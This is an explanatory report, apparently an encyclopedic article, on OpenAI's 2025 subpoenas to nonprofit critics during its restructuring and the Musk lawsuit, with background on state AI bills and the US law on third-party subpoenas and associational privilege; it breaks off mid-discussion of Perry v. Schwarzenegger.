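# How frontier AI companies treat advocacy groups and critics in policy fights

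## The companies, the advocacy groups and the fights between them

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. Advocacy groups are nonprofits that try to change law, policy or corporate behaviour. Since 2024 the companies and the groups have fought over state AI bills, the safety of children who talk to chatbots, and OpenAI's plan to change from a charity-controlled organisation into something closer to an ordinary company. The companies have at stake the rules on their main product and, in OpenAI's case, tens of billions of dollars of investment. The groups want a say in how companies build a powerful technology, and some also want a very large pool of charitable wealth to stay under charitable control.

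Some of these fights ended in negotiated deals. In others, companies, their executives or allied political groups demanded their opponents' records, questioned who paid them or spent money against them.

Most of the documented conduct concerns OpenAI, partly because of its unusual position. Its business developed under a charity, so its plans gave other charities and state attorneys general a reason to step in. It was also defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, which let its lawyers demand documents from outsiders. The thinner record for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI is weak evidence that they behaved better.

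### The groups

Encode began in 2020 as a youth organisation and by 2025 was a policy group with about three staff. It helped draft California's AI transparency law, SB 53, and criticised OpenAI's restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The Midas Project, founded by Tyler Johnston, is also very small. It tracks whether AI companies keep their public promises, and it organised an open letter about the restructuring. OpenAI subpoenaed both groups in 2025.

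The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is older and much richer. It works on extreme risks from technology and drew wide attention in 2023 with an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity is a single-issue group that formed to oppose OpenAI's conversion and backed a California bill that would have blocked it.

The remaining groups were established long before the disputes over chatbots began. The San Francisco Foundation is a community foundation that pools local donors' money and makes grants in the Bay Area. It and LatinoProsperity, a nonprofit concerned with Latino wealth, led the coalition now named EyesOnOpenAI. The coalition says in one place that it has "over 50" member organisations and in another that it has "more than 60". Common Sense Media reviews films, games and apps for parents and lobbies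 on children's online safety. Public Citizen is a consumer-rights group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971.

These groups have different concerns. Encode and the Future of Life Institute worry about catastrophic risk, the San Francisco Foundation's coalition about who ends up with OpenAI's charitable wealth, and Common Sense Media about teenagers. A group can oppose OpenAI on one of these issues and have no view on the others.

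Most American advocacy nonprofits fall into one of two tax categories. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) is a social-welfare group. Its donors get no deduction, but it may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity. Neither generally has to name its donors publicly, so accusations of secret backing are easy to make and hard to disprove.

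A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. It must disclose its donors. If a donor is a 501(c)(4), the public learns that group's name but usually not who funded it.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Investors' returns were capped, any excess belonged to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the whole enterprise.

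In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. The business would be run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and do charitable work in health care, education and science. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to collect all of a $40 billion funding round led by the investor SoftBank.

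A charity has no owners who can sue when its managers give away its assets, so American states assign that job to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California can supervise out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there, under a statute that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) cited in its eventual agreement with OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, was also investigating.

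Other charities had no vote, but they could petition California Attorney General Rob Bonta. A coalition of about 60 members did so on 9 April 2025, which formally obliged him to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The petitioners wanted Bonta to halt the conversion until he had determined the full market value of OpenAI's nonprofit assets, which they put at up to $300 billion, and had ordered OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits. Attorneys general had set a precedent in the 1990s, when they made nonprofit health-care providers in California give up their charitable assets on becoming for-profit companies. One of the petition's signatories, the California Wellness Foundation, was created through such a transfer, as its chief executive pointed out in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California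 Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.

Less than a month later, OpenAI changed course. On 5 May 2025, in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it made "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general. The coalition has since described itself as a driving force behind the reversal. That is plausible, and OpenAI's wording partly supports it, but the attorneys general, unlike the coalition, could have gone to court. The petitioners did not get their main demand, which was to move the assets to independent nonprofits.

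The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the new corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. That stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft has roughly 27%, and employees and other investors have the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

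The Foundation controls the corporation through a special class of stock, Class N, which lets it appoint and remove all the corporation's directors. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General's Office, directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money, when they decide safety and security issues. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also give the Attorney General's Office 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or of mission. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that OpenAI had made several changes to the plan because of the talks and was better for it.

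Critics disagree about how much this control is worth. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it "is illusory", because nobody could point to a case of the nonprofit imposing its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion, was milder. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) judged the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a clear step down from the old structure. It noted that nearly the same people sit on both boards, and that other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The boards still overlapped heavily in September 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and became only the second of its 11 members without a seat on the corporate board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*,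 a critics' scorecard.

OpenAI's rule that the mission comes first covers safety and security decisions, but Not For Private Gain expressed regret that it does not explicitly extend to lobbying. When OpenAI decides how to treat a critic or a bill, its directors may generally weigh shareholders' interests as any public benefit corporation's directors would.

The price is also in dispute. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), Aguilar and Bracy, two members of EyesOnOpenAI, complained that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. Delaware had hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as its financial adviser, but the state's announcement gave no valuation. Aguilar and Bracy also reported that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. In November 2026 Bonta sued the company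 on a separate matter, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board after three years. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. His central claim was breach of charitable trust. He alleged that he had given money for a specific charitable purpose, on the terms that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source, and that the defendants had broken those terms while enriching themselves. He later added Microsoft as a defendant, accusing it of helping them. He also added his own AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff, claiming that OpenAI was stifling competition.

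OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not control the company himself. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to freeze the conversion. She ruled that Musk had not shown he was likely to win, and that his group's unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for control of the nonprofit undermined his claim of irreparable harm (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*). But in January 2026 she sent the main claims to trial. *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that her ruling quoted a private note Brockman wrote in 2017, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit".

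On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed. Musk had missed a three-year time limit, so the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. The judge suggested that he would struggle on appeal because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. A week later, his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on the antitrust claims,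 according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*.

The verdict therefore settles little between OpenAI and the advocacy groups. Less than two weeks earlier, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition had asked Bonta to reopen his agreement, citing documents from the trial. These included text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that, in the coalition's view, raised doubts about the board's independence. The request appears in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

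The advocacy group Encode filed an amicus brief in the case, supporting Musk's request to freeze the conversion. An amicus brief is a written argument from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit, and the court may take it into account. Filing one does not show that a group takes money or direction from the side it supports, but OpenAI pointed to Encode's role in the case when it defended its subpoena.

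### The bills

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, similarly requires developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named both among the state frameworks it supports, while asking Congress for a federal law that would override state rules on the same risks.

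The California chatbot measures are mainly about children. SB 243, which became law in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed the same month, would have barred such chatbots for minors if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then prepared rival ballot measures on child safety before agreeing on a joint one.

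| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI |
| October 2024 | Delaware's attorney general opens a review of OpenAI's plans |
| December 2024 | OpenAI proposes to end the nonprofit's control |
| April 2025 | Charities and unions petition California's attorney general |
| May 2025 | OpenAI says that the nonprofit will keep control |
| 2025 | OpenAI subpoenas nonprofit critics |
| September 2025 | SB 53 becomes law in California |
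| October 2025 | OpenAI completes the restructuring |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| May 2026 | Musk loses at trial |
| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents |

### Companies, executives and outside groups

Accounts of these fights often attribute the actions of different people to "OpenAI" or "the AI industry". A company acts when its employees, lawyers or lobbyists act on its behalf, or when it spends its own money. OpenAI's subpoenas were acts of the company. Executives act privately when they give their own money or speak for themselves. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation of AI, count as private unless someone shows that OpenAI directed them. An outside group is responsible for its own advertisements and messages, whoever funds it. They are evidence about a funder only to the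 extent that the funder chose them, approved them, or knew about them and kept paying.

Individuals and companies can be hard to separate within a single dispute. Musk began his lawsuit as an individual, but by the end of 2024 his company had joined him as a plaintiff. A person's job title also does not show whether they are speaking for their company. When news of the subpoenas broke, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended them on the company's behalf, while Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, publicly criticised them, speaking only for himself.

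## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers used the Musk lawsuit to subpoena records from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company's restructuring. These were third-party subpoenas, which demand documents or testimony from someone outside the case. In a federal lawsuit, each side's lawyers can issue them during discovery, the evidence-gathering stage, without first asking the judge. A recipient can object in writing and withhold the documents. Lawyers who still want them must then ask the judge to order the recipient to comply.

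### Who received subpoenas, and when

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) names seven nonprofits: Encode, The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the online campaign group Ekō, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST).

Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, each received a subpoena in August 2025, early in the month according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home on a Tuesday evening, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. On 19 August a process server knocked on Tyler Johnston's door in Oklahoma, but Johnston, The Midas Project's only employee, was in California. He received two 15-page subpoenas by email instead, one addressed to him and one to the organisation. Max Tegmark, president of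 the Future of Life Institute, also received a personal subpoena in August, and the institute received its own on 2 October.

The San Francisco Standard broke the story in September, and early coverage gave the impression that OpenAI sought only links to Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The wider demands became a public controversy on 10 October, when Calvin described them in a thread on X. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he had waited until Governor Newsom signed SB 53 so that a quarrel between Encode and OpenAI would not distract from the bill.

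Encode had a small role in the Musk case through its amicus brief. Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee, wrote that The Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had filed no such brief. Page had worked with several of the subpoena recipients on an open letter against the restructuring, so he is not a neutral observer. But OpenAI's own explanation is consistent with his account. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, justified the subpoenas to groups other than Encode by pointing to their campaigns against the restructuring, which he said had backed Musk's position. He cited no court filings by those groups.

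### The nine requests to Encode

Kwon published the list of documents OpenAI had demanded, and thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a blog post highly critical of the company, transcribed it in full. Several requests refer to "You or ENCODE", which suggests that the list comes from the subpoena addressed to Calvin personally.

| No. | Documents demanded | Limited to Musk, his alleged allies or a takeover bid? |
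|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any involvement by Musk in the founding of Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Any coordination with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Zuckerberg in Encode's advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 3 | Communications with those same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Gifts, loans or investments from Musk, whether made or only considered | Yes |
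| 5 | Records showing every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | Everything on OpenAI's governance or structure and any change to it | No |
| 7 | Everything on SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Any involvement by Musk in an open letter to OpenAI about the restructuring | Yes |
| 9 | Everything on Musk's February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | Yes |

Six of the nine requests fit OpenAI's stated purpose, at least in subject. Meta and Zuckerberg appear because Musk had approached Zuckerberg about helping to finance the $97.4 billion bid, which a court filing showed (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*). OpenAI also alleges, on a web page about its dispute with Musk, that the two men coordinated in repeated attempts to undermine its mission. Calvin said that Encode could easily answer the questions about Musk and Zuckerberg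 because it had no such documents. Even thezvi found no fault with request 4, which concerned money from Musk.

The other three requests have no such limit. Request 5 covers every donor, including those with no connection to Musk. However, OpenAI's lawyers asked only for documents "sufficient to show" the funding sources, so a list might have been enough.

Request 6 is much more burdensome. Encode had campaigned on OpenAI's structure for months, so "all documents and communications" on that subject would include most of its work on the restructuring. Read literally, the request covers drafts, internal arguments about tactics, messages to allies and journalists, and any correspondence with the two attorneys general who were then deciding whether to allow the deal. OpenAI already had its own governance records, so it could learn from Encode's files only what other people had been saying about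 them.

Request 7 caused the most anger. Encode had helped draft SB 53, and Calvin said the request covered his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that some of the messages involved former OpenAI staff, whose conversations with an advocacy group would have gone to the company they had left.

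In request 7, OpenAI's lawyers asked for all documents on the bill, "including" any about Musk's involvement. In request 8, they asked only for documents about Musk's involvement in the open letter. They could have limited request 7 in the same way by changing a few words, and it would then have served the purpose that Kwon later gave for it.

### The subpoenas to Johnston and to LASST

Kwon also published Johnston's subpoena as evidence that OpenAI had no particular interest in SB 53. The subpoena doesn't mention the bill. It includes the clauses about Musk and Meta, along with demands for all of The Midas Project's funding sources and everything on OpenAI's governance and possible changes to it. OpenAI's lawyers also demanded documents on potential investment in OpenAI by for-profit companies.

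Johnston wrote that OpenAI was in practice asking the Midas Project for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public it had spoken to about the restructuring. The group had published The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and its open letter had gathered more than 10,000 signatures. Johnston would happily have told the company that Musk did not fund him. He told Field that the group's public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year.

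Johnston's subpoena therefore supports Kwon on a narrow point, that OpenAI did not ask every critic about SB 53. But Encode was not the only group asked for records of its work on legislation. LASST's subpoena reportedly covered all documents on two other California bills: SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have blocked OpenAI's conversion. The most common demand in the published accounts was for documents on OpenAI's governance and structure, and the recipients were then trying to influence a state decision on that subject.

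### OpenAI's defence

Kwon defended the subpoenas in two posts on X, but the strongest justification for them is OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. OpenAI countersued in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), and on 12 August Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims. OpenAI accused Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign" through lawsuits, social media posts and statements to the press, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim* (2025). The surviving claims were for unfair competition and tortious interference (wrongfully damaging someone's business relationships). Both concerned Musk's decision to publicise his offer for the nonprofit's assets, according to Swift's *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (2025).

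If Musk had secretly paid charities to attack OpenAI, those payments could have been part of the same campaign. Page accepted that the counterclaims gave OpenAI a right to relevant information from outsiders, as long as the requests were narrow and well founded. But James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how funding by Musk would bear on the lawsuit, especially when the suspected links were so speculative.

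Kwon himself put more weight on Encode's conduct. He wrote that Encode was one of the first outsiders to file in support of Musk, and that an organisation that "inserts" itself into active litigation should expect the standard legal process. A subpoena carries no penalty and assigns no fault. Page replied that filing an amicus brief does not make an organisation a party to the case, that nonprofits routinely file them on policy questions, and that subpoenaing them for it is highly unusual. Encode's brief addressed only whether halting the restructuring would serve the public interest. Delaware's attorney general had also filed a brief in the case. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such litigation for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way. Even if Kwon's argument justifies the subpoena to Encode, it cannot justify one to The Midas Project, which had filed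 nothing.

Kwon said he wanted the information because Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk and wanted to know whether a competitor was backing it. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, had earlier described a similar aim of transparency about who funded the groups and whether the backers held stakes in rivals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Page noted that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. OpenAI may reasonably have wanted more evidence than Encode's own statement, and request 5 would have produced it. Requests 6 and 7 would have produced mostly information about politics, with very little about funding.

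In his second post, Kwon argued that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents, and that the two sides then object, negotiate and narrow the list. He said critics were fixating on one word and ignoring the hundreds around it. American litigation often does work this way, so a broad clause is not necessarily a threat. But the argument fits the Encode case badly. Without the word "all", request 7 would still be about SB 53 rather than Musk, and the narrowing seems never to have happened. Calvin said that Encode sent its objections and OpenAI did not reply, although Kwon described the contacts between the lawyers as civil and professional. A small group also has to find and pay a lawyer before it can negotiate.

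Kwon's answer is stronger on the most vivid part of Calvin's story, the deputy at his door. Kwon wrote that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that the server had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin told Field that he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether Calvin expected the visit, but handing over a subpoena in person is ordinary practice. Musk's side had to try 11 times to serve a former interim chief executive of OpenAI before a magistrate judge allowed delivery by Federal Express, according to Eslinger (2025), in *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*. Kwon's posts did not answer Calvin's better objection, which was to ask why OpenAI also needed to subpoena an employee's private messages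 when it could put its questions to Encode at its office, and had done so.

Kwon's last point was that none of this concerned SB 53, because OpenAI "did not oppose" the bill and had only offered comments to harmonise it with other standards. Calvin regards those comments as an attempt to gut the bill. They included a proposal to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international safety agreements. Request 7 is a problem for OpenAI on either view. Its lawyers served the subpoena in August, while the bill was still under negotiation, and Newsom signed the bill at the end of September. Even a company that wanted only modest amendments would have gained from reading the private correspondence of the bill's supporters in those weeks. Kwon also wrote, in the same post, that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB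 53. By his own account, then, the company was interested in who was behind the bill, even if it did not object to the bill itself.

### The court's order of August 2025

A magistrate judge, who settles disputes over evidence before trial, had at first let OpenAI investigate Musk's efforts to acquire the company. OpenAI then asked the court to order Meta to hand over its documents about the bid. Meta objected that OpenAI should get them from Musk and xAI. According to the Malay Mail (2025), Musk's lawyers told the court that they had already supplied documents on the bid and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case.

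The judge said the court was reconsidering its earlier permission after seeing "the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was trying "to drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that by 29 August the judge had blocked further discovery by OpenAI into the bid and held that questions about it, and about any part Meta and Zuckerberg had played, must wait.

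The order postponed the inquiry into the bid but did not bar OpenAI from pursuing it later. The court was deciding a dispute between OpenAI, Musk and Meta over whether the bid belonged in that phase of the case, and it did not rule on the nonprofits' objections. The order weakened request 9 to Encode, which was about the bid, and the parts of requests 2 and 3 that dealt with Meta. It did not directly affect requests 5, 6 and 7, which the recipients minded most.

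Calvin described the ruling carefully, writing that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI "more broadly" for its behaviour in discovery. thezvi went further than the order supports, telling Kwon that the judge had admonished OpenAI for how far it went beyond asking whether Encode was working with competitors. No court is known to have ruled on whether the subpoenas to the nonprofits were proper.

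The judge's rebuke came in a case where all sides fought hard over discovery and OpenAI was often the one resisting. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a list of rulings in the case, records orders that made OpenAI hand over documents on Altman's brief dismissal in 2023 and on its planning for the restructuring. In July a judge had criticized both sides in what Law360's headline called an "over-litigated" suit. This gives some support to Kwon's account of the subpoenas as normal legal practice in a bitter case, but it does less to explain why OpenAI subpoenaed a one-person charity in Oklahoma. OpenAI's lawyers also continued after the August order, and the Future of Life Institute's subpoena arrived more than a month later. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called the demands "quite broad".

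### How the recipients responded, and what it cost them

Encode formally replied that it would not hand over any documents because Musk did not fund it. "They have not said anything since," Calvin told Goldman in October. Kwon similarly said that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, and that discovery had closed. As of late October, Johnston had also avoided producing the full set of documents. Neither he nor Calvin described OpenAI asking a judge to enforce the subpoenas.

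OpenAI was willing to go to court over other witnesses. In September it complained to the judge that two close associates of Musk, Shivon Zilis and Jared Birchall, had not complied with subpoenas for their electronic messages, according to MLex (2025). OpenAI's requests to Encode had named both as people through whom Musk might have acted. The contrast suggests that the nonprofits' records mattered much less to OpenAI's case than Zilis's and Birchall's did. Critics can take this as a sign that OpenAI's purpose was to make the demand rather than to get the records. It is equally consistent with lawyers who requested records widely at first, found nothing promising and moved to better sources.

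Months before OpenAI subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, the foundation told the company at a meeting that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, said that OpenAI's representatives did not answer the foundation's own questions about the restructuring at that meeting. The subpoena contained a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, along with a demand for everything connected to OpenAI's structure and governance. Bell called it a "fishing expedition" to find out what the foundation was planning. A wish for documents to back up the foundation's assurance could explain the questions about Musk, but not the rest of the subpoena.

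Grimmelmann expected recipients to face expensive records searches and large legal bills, whether they complied or asked a court to cancel the subpoena. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay, and compared the episode to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised his social network, X. Recipients have described smaller bills than Grimmelmann expected. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. That is a significant amount for an organisation of three people, and Encode was lucky to find lawyers who would volunteer.

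Johnston said that after the subpoenas he tried to buy legal insurance and every insurer turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. The claim rests on his word alone, but it is specific. The harm he describes would outlast the case, and it could have happened without OpenAI intending it. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

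Whether the subpoenas silenced anyone is harder to establish. Calvin and Johnston became much better known because of them, and Johnston discussed his on a podcast episode, *Why OpenAI is trying to silence its critics*, from the Future of Life Institute, which had also been subpoenaed. He believed that a less experienced or more easily frightened person might have given way. The people and groups most likely to be deterred would leave no evidence of it. A former employee might decide not to talk to a watchdog, for example, or a small charity might decide not to sign the next open letter. Bell made a different complaint, calling the subpoenas "a bit of a distraction technique". Reporters were writing about them in the same weeks that the attorneys general were settling the future of OpenAI's charitable assets.

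### Dissent inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's thread the same day. He wrote, "This doesn't seem great," and said he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He commended Calvin for speaking up but took no position on SB 53.

Achiam's argument was about power more than law. He wrote that misuse of power comes from many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges. He recalled what he considered OpenAI's most serious crisis, over agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, had exposed them, and Achiam said that OpenAI had recognised the mistake and corrected it. He concluded that OpenAI could lose all the trust it had earned if it even seemed to put "the little guy in our crosshairs". He agreed with Kwon that Musk was out to get the company, but he thought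 OpenAI had plenty of public material to fight him with.

Achiam's post shows that a senior employee who shared OpenAI's view of Musk still thought the tactic was wrong. It is not evidence about the company's motive, because Achiam did not claim to know who had approved the subpoenas or why. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company had known about the subpoenas.

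Lee, the journalist, suggested that OpenAI may have hired habitually aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. The mixture of narrow and sweeping requests fits this theory quite well, as does OpenAI's failure to follow them up. But Lee did not think it excused the company, and Kwon's posts in October 2025 make it matter less who drafted the requests, because they adopted the requests as OpenAI's own. As chief strategy officer, Kwon could have withdrawn the Encode subpoena or apologised for it if he thought outside lawyers had gone too far. He instead called it routine and said that OpenAI was still curious about the answers.

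### The subpoenas after the restructuring

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October, less than three weeks after Calvin's thread. The magistrate judge had put off the subject of Musk's bid, but it came up again at the trial the following spring. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers opened the door to wide-ranging evidence about the bid on 30 April 2026, when they failed to object to a document during his cross-examination.

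The subpoenas have remained a grievance among charities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI foundation has other nonprofits on edge* lists them among the reasons nonprofit leaders distrust the OpenAI Foundation. Other reasons include its close ties to the business and the lack of any rule requiring it to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year. The Chronicle attributes the subpoenas to the Foundation itself, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent was in fact a defendant in the lawsuit alongside the business, with the same lawyers.

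## What the law protects when a company demands a critic's records

A critic subpoenaed by a company has two main grounds for refusing in an American court. The ordinary rules for gathering evidence limit what any litigant may demand from someone outside the case. The associational privilege, a First Amendment protection, protects a group from being forced to disclose its members, donors and internal communications. Both grounds are fairly strong once a judge reviews the demand, but many subpoena disputes never reach a judge, and OpenAI's disputes with its nonprofit critics apparently did not.

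### From the subpoena to a court order

Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer in a federal lawsuit can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, but must notify the other parties before serving a demand for documents.

Rule 26 sets the limits on what the lawyer can ask for. The material must be relevant to a claim or defence in the lawsuit, it must not be privileged, and the demand must be proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court considers:

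- the importance of the issues
- the money at stake
- each side's access to the information
- the parties' resources
- how far the material would help to settle the dispute
- whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit

A judge must also limit a demand if the party making it could get the same material from a cheaper or more convenient source. Even reasonable curiosity about its critics is not enough to justify a company's demand for their records.

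Rule 45 also requires whoever issues a subpoena to take reasonable steps to avoid causing the recipient undue burden or expense. A judge can penalise a lawyer or litigant who fails to do so, for instance by making them pay the recipient's legal fees.

A recipient can object to the subpoena in writing or ask a court to quash (cancel) or narrow it. An objection is much cheaper because it can be a letter from a lawyer. It is due within 14 days or by the compliance deadline, whichever comes first. A recipient who claims a privilege must also describe the withheld documents well enough for the other side to assess the claim, which can take a long time if there are thousands of emails. A recipient who ignores the subpoena risks being held in contempt of court.

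If the recipient objects, the company can negotiate, drop the matter or file a motion to compel, which asks a judge to order compliance. The company normally files this motion in a federal court near the recipient, so OpenAI might have had to pursue Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project in Oklahoma. That court could then have transferred the dispute to California.

Encode objected and says it heard nothing more. OpenAI broke no rule by staying silent. But when a company drops a demand this way, no judge decides whether the demand was lawful, and the recipient usually pays its own costs. A careful recipient also keeps every document the subpoena might cover until the matter is clearly over.

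If a judge orders compliance, the order must protect anyone who is not a party to the lawsuit from significant expense. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, applied this rule to an advocacy group in *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013). Legal Voice, a women's rights nonprofit, had taken part in making Washington State's rules on emergency contraception. Opponents of those rules sued the state and subpoenaed the group, which spent about $20,000 to comply. The appeals court held that this expense was plainly significant and that the opponents had to pay enough of it to make the rest insignificant. But it refused to penalise them for issuing the subpoena, because it found neither bad faith nor an undue burden. A nonprofit can therefore recover much of the cost of obeying an order more easily than the cost of fighting a demand that the company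 later drops.

### The associational privilege

The privilege goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama's attorney general, John Patterson, wanted to drive the NAACP, the country's leading Black civil rights organisation, out of the state. Citizen Tribune's *Supreme Court bolsters donors' free speech rights* recounts that he sought its local membership lists as part of that effort. The NAACP produced other records but refused to name its ordinary members, and a state judge fined it $100,000 for contempt. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the fine. The NAACP had shown that members had lost jobs and received threats after their names became public. Private citizens carried out these reprisals, but the justices held the state responsible for an order that would expose more people to them.

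The Constitution restrains governments, not companies, but the privilege still applies between private litigants because a judge's order to hand over documents is an act of government, whoever asked for it. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the leading case in California's federal courts, the dispute over documents had private people on both sides. Two same-sex couples challenging Proposition 8, the ballot measure that had banned same-sex marriage in California, wanted the internal strategy messages of the campaign behind it.

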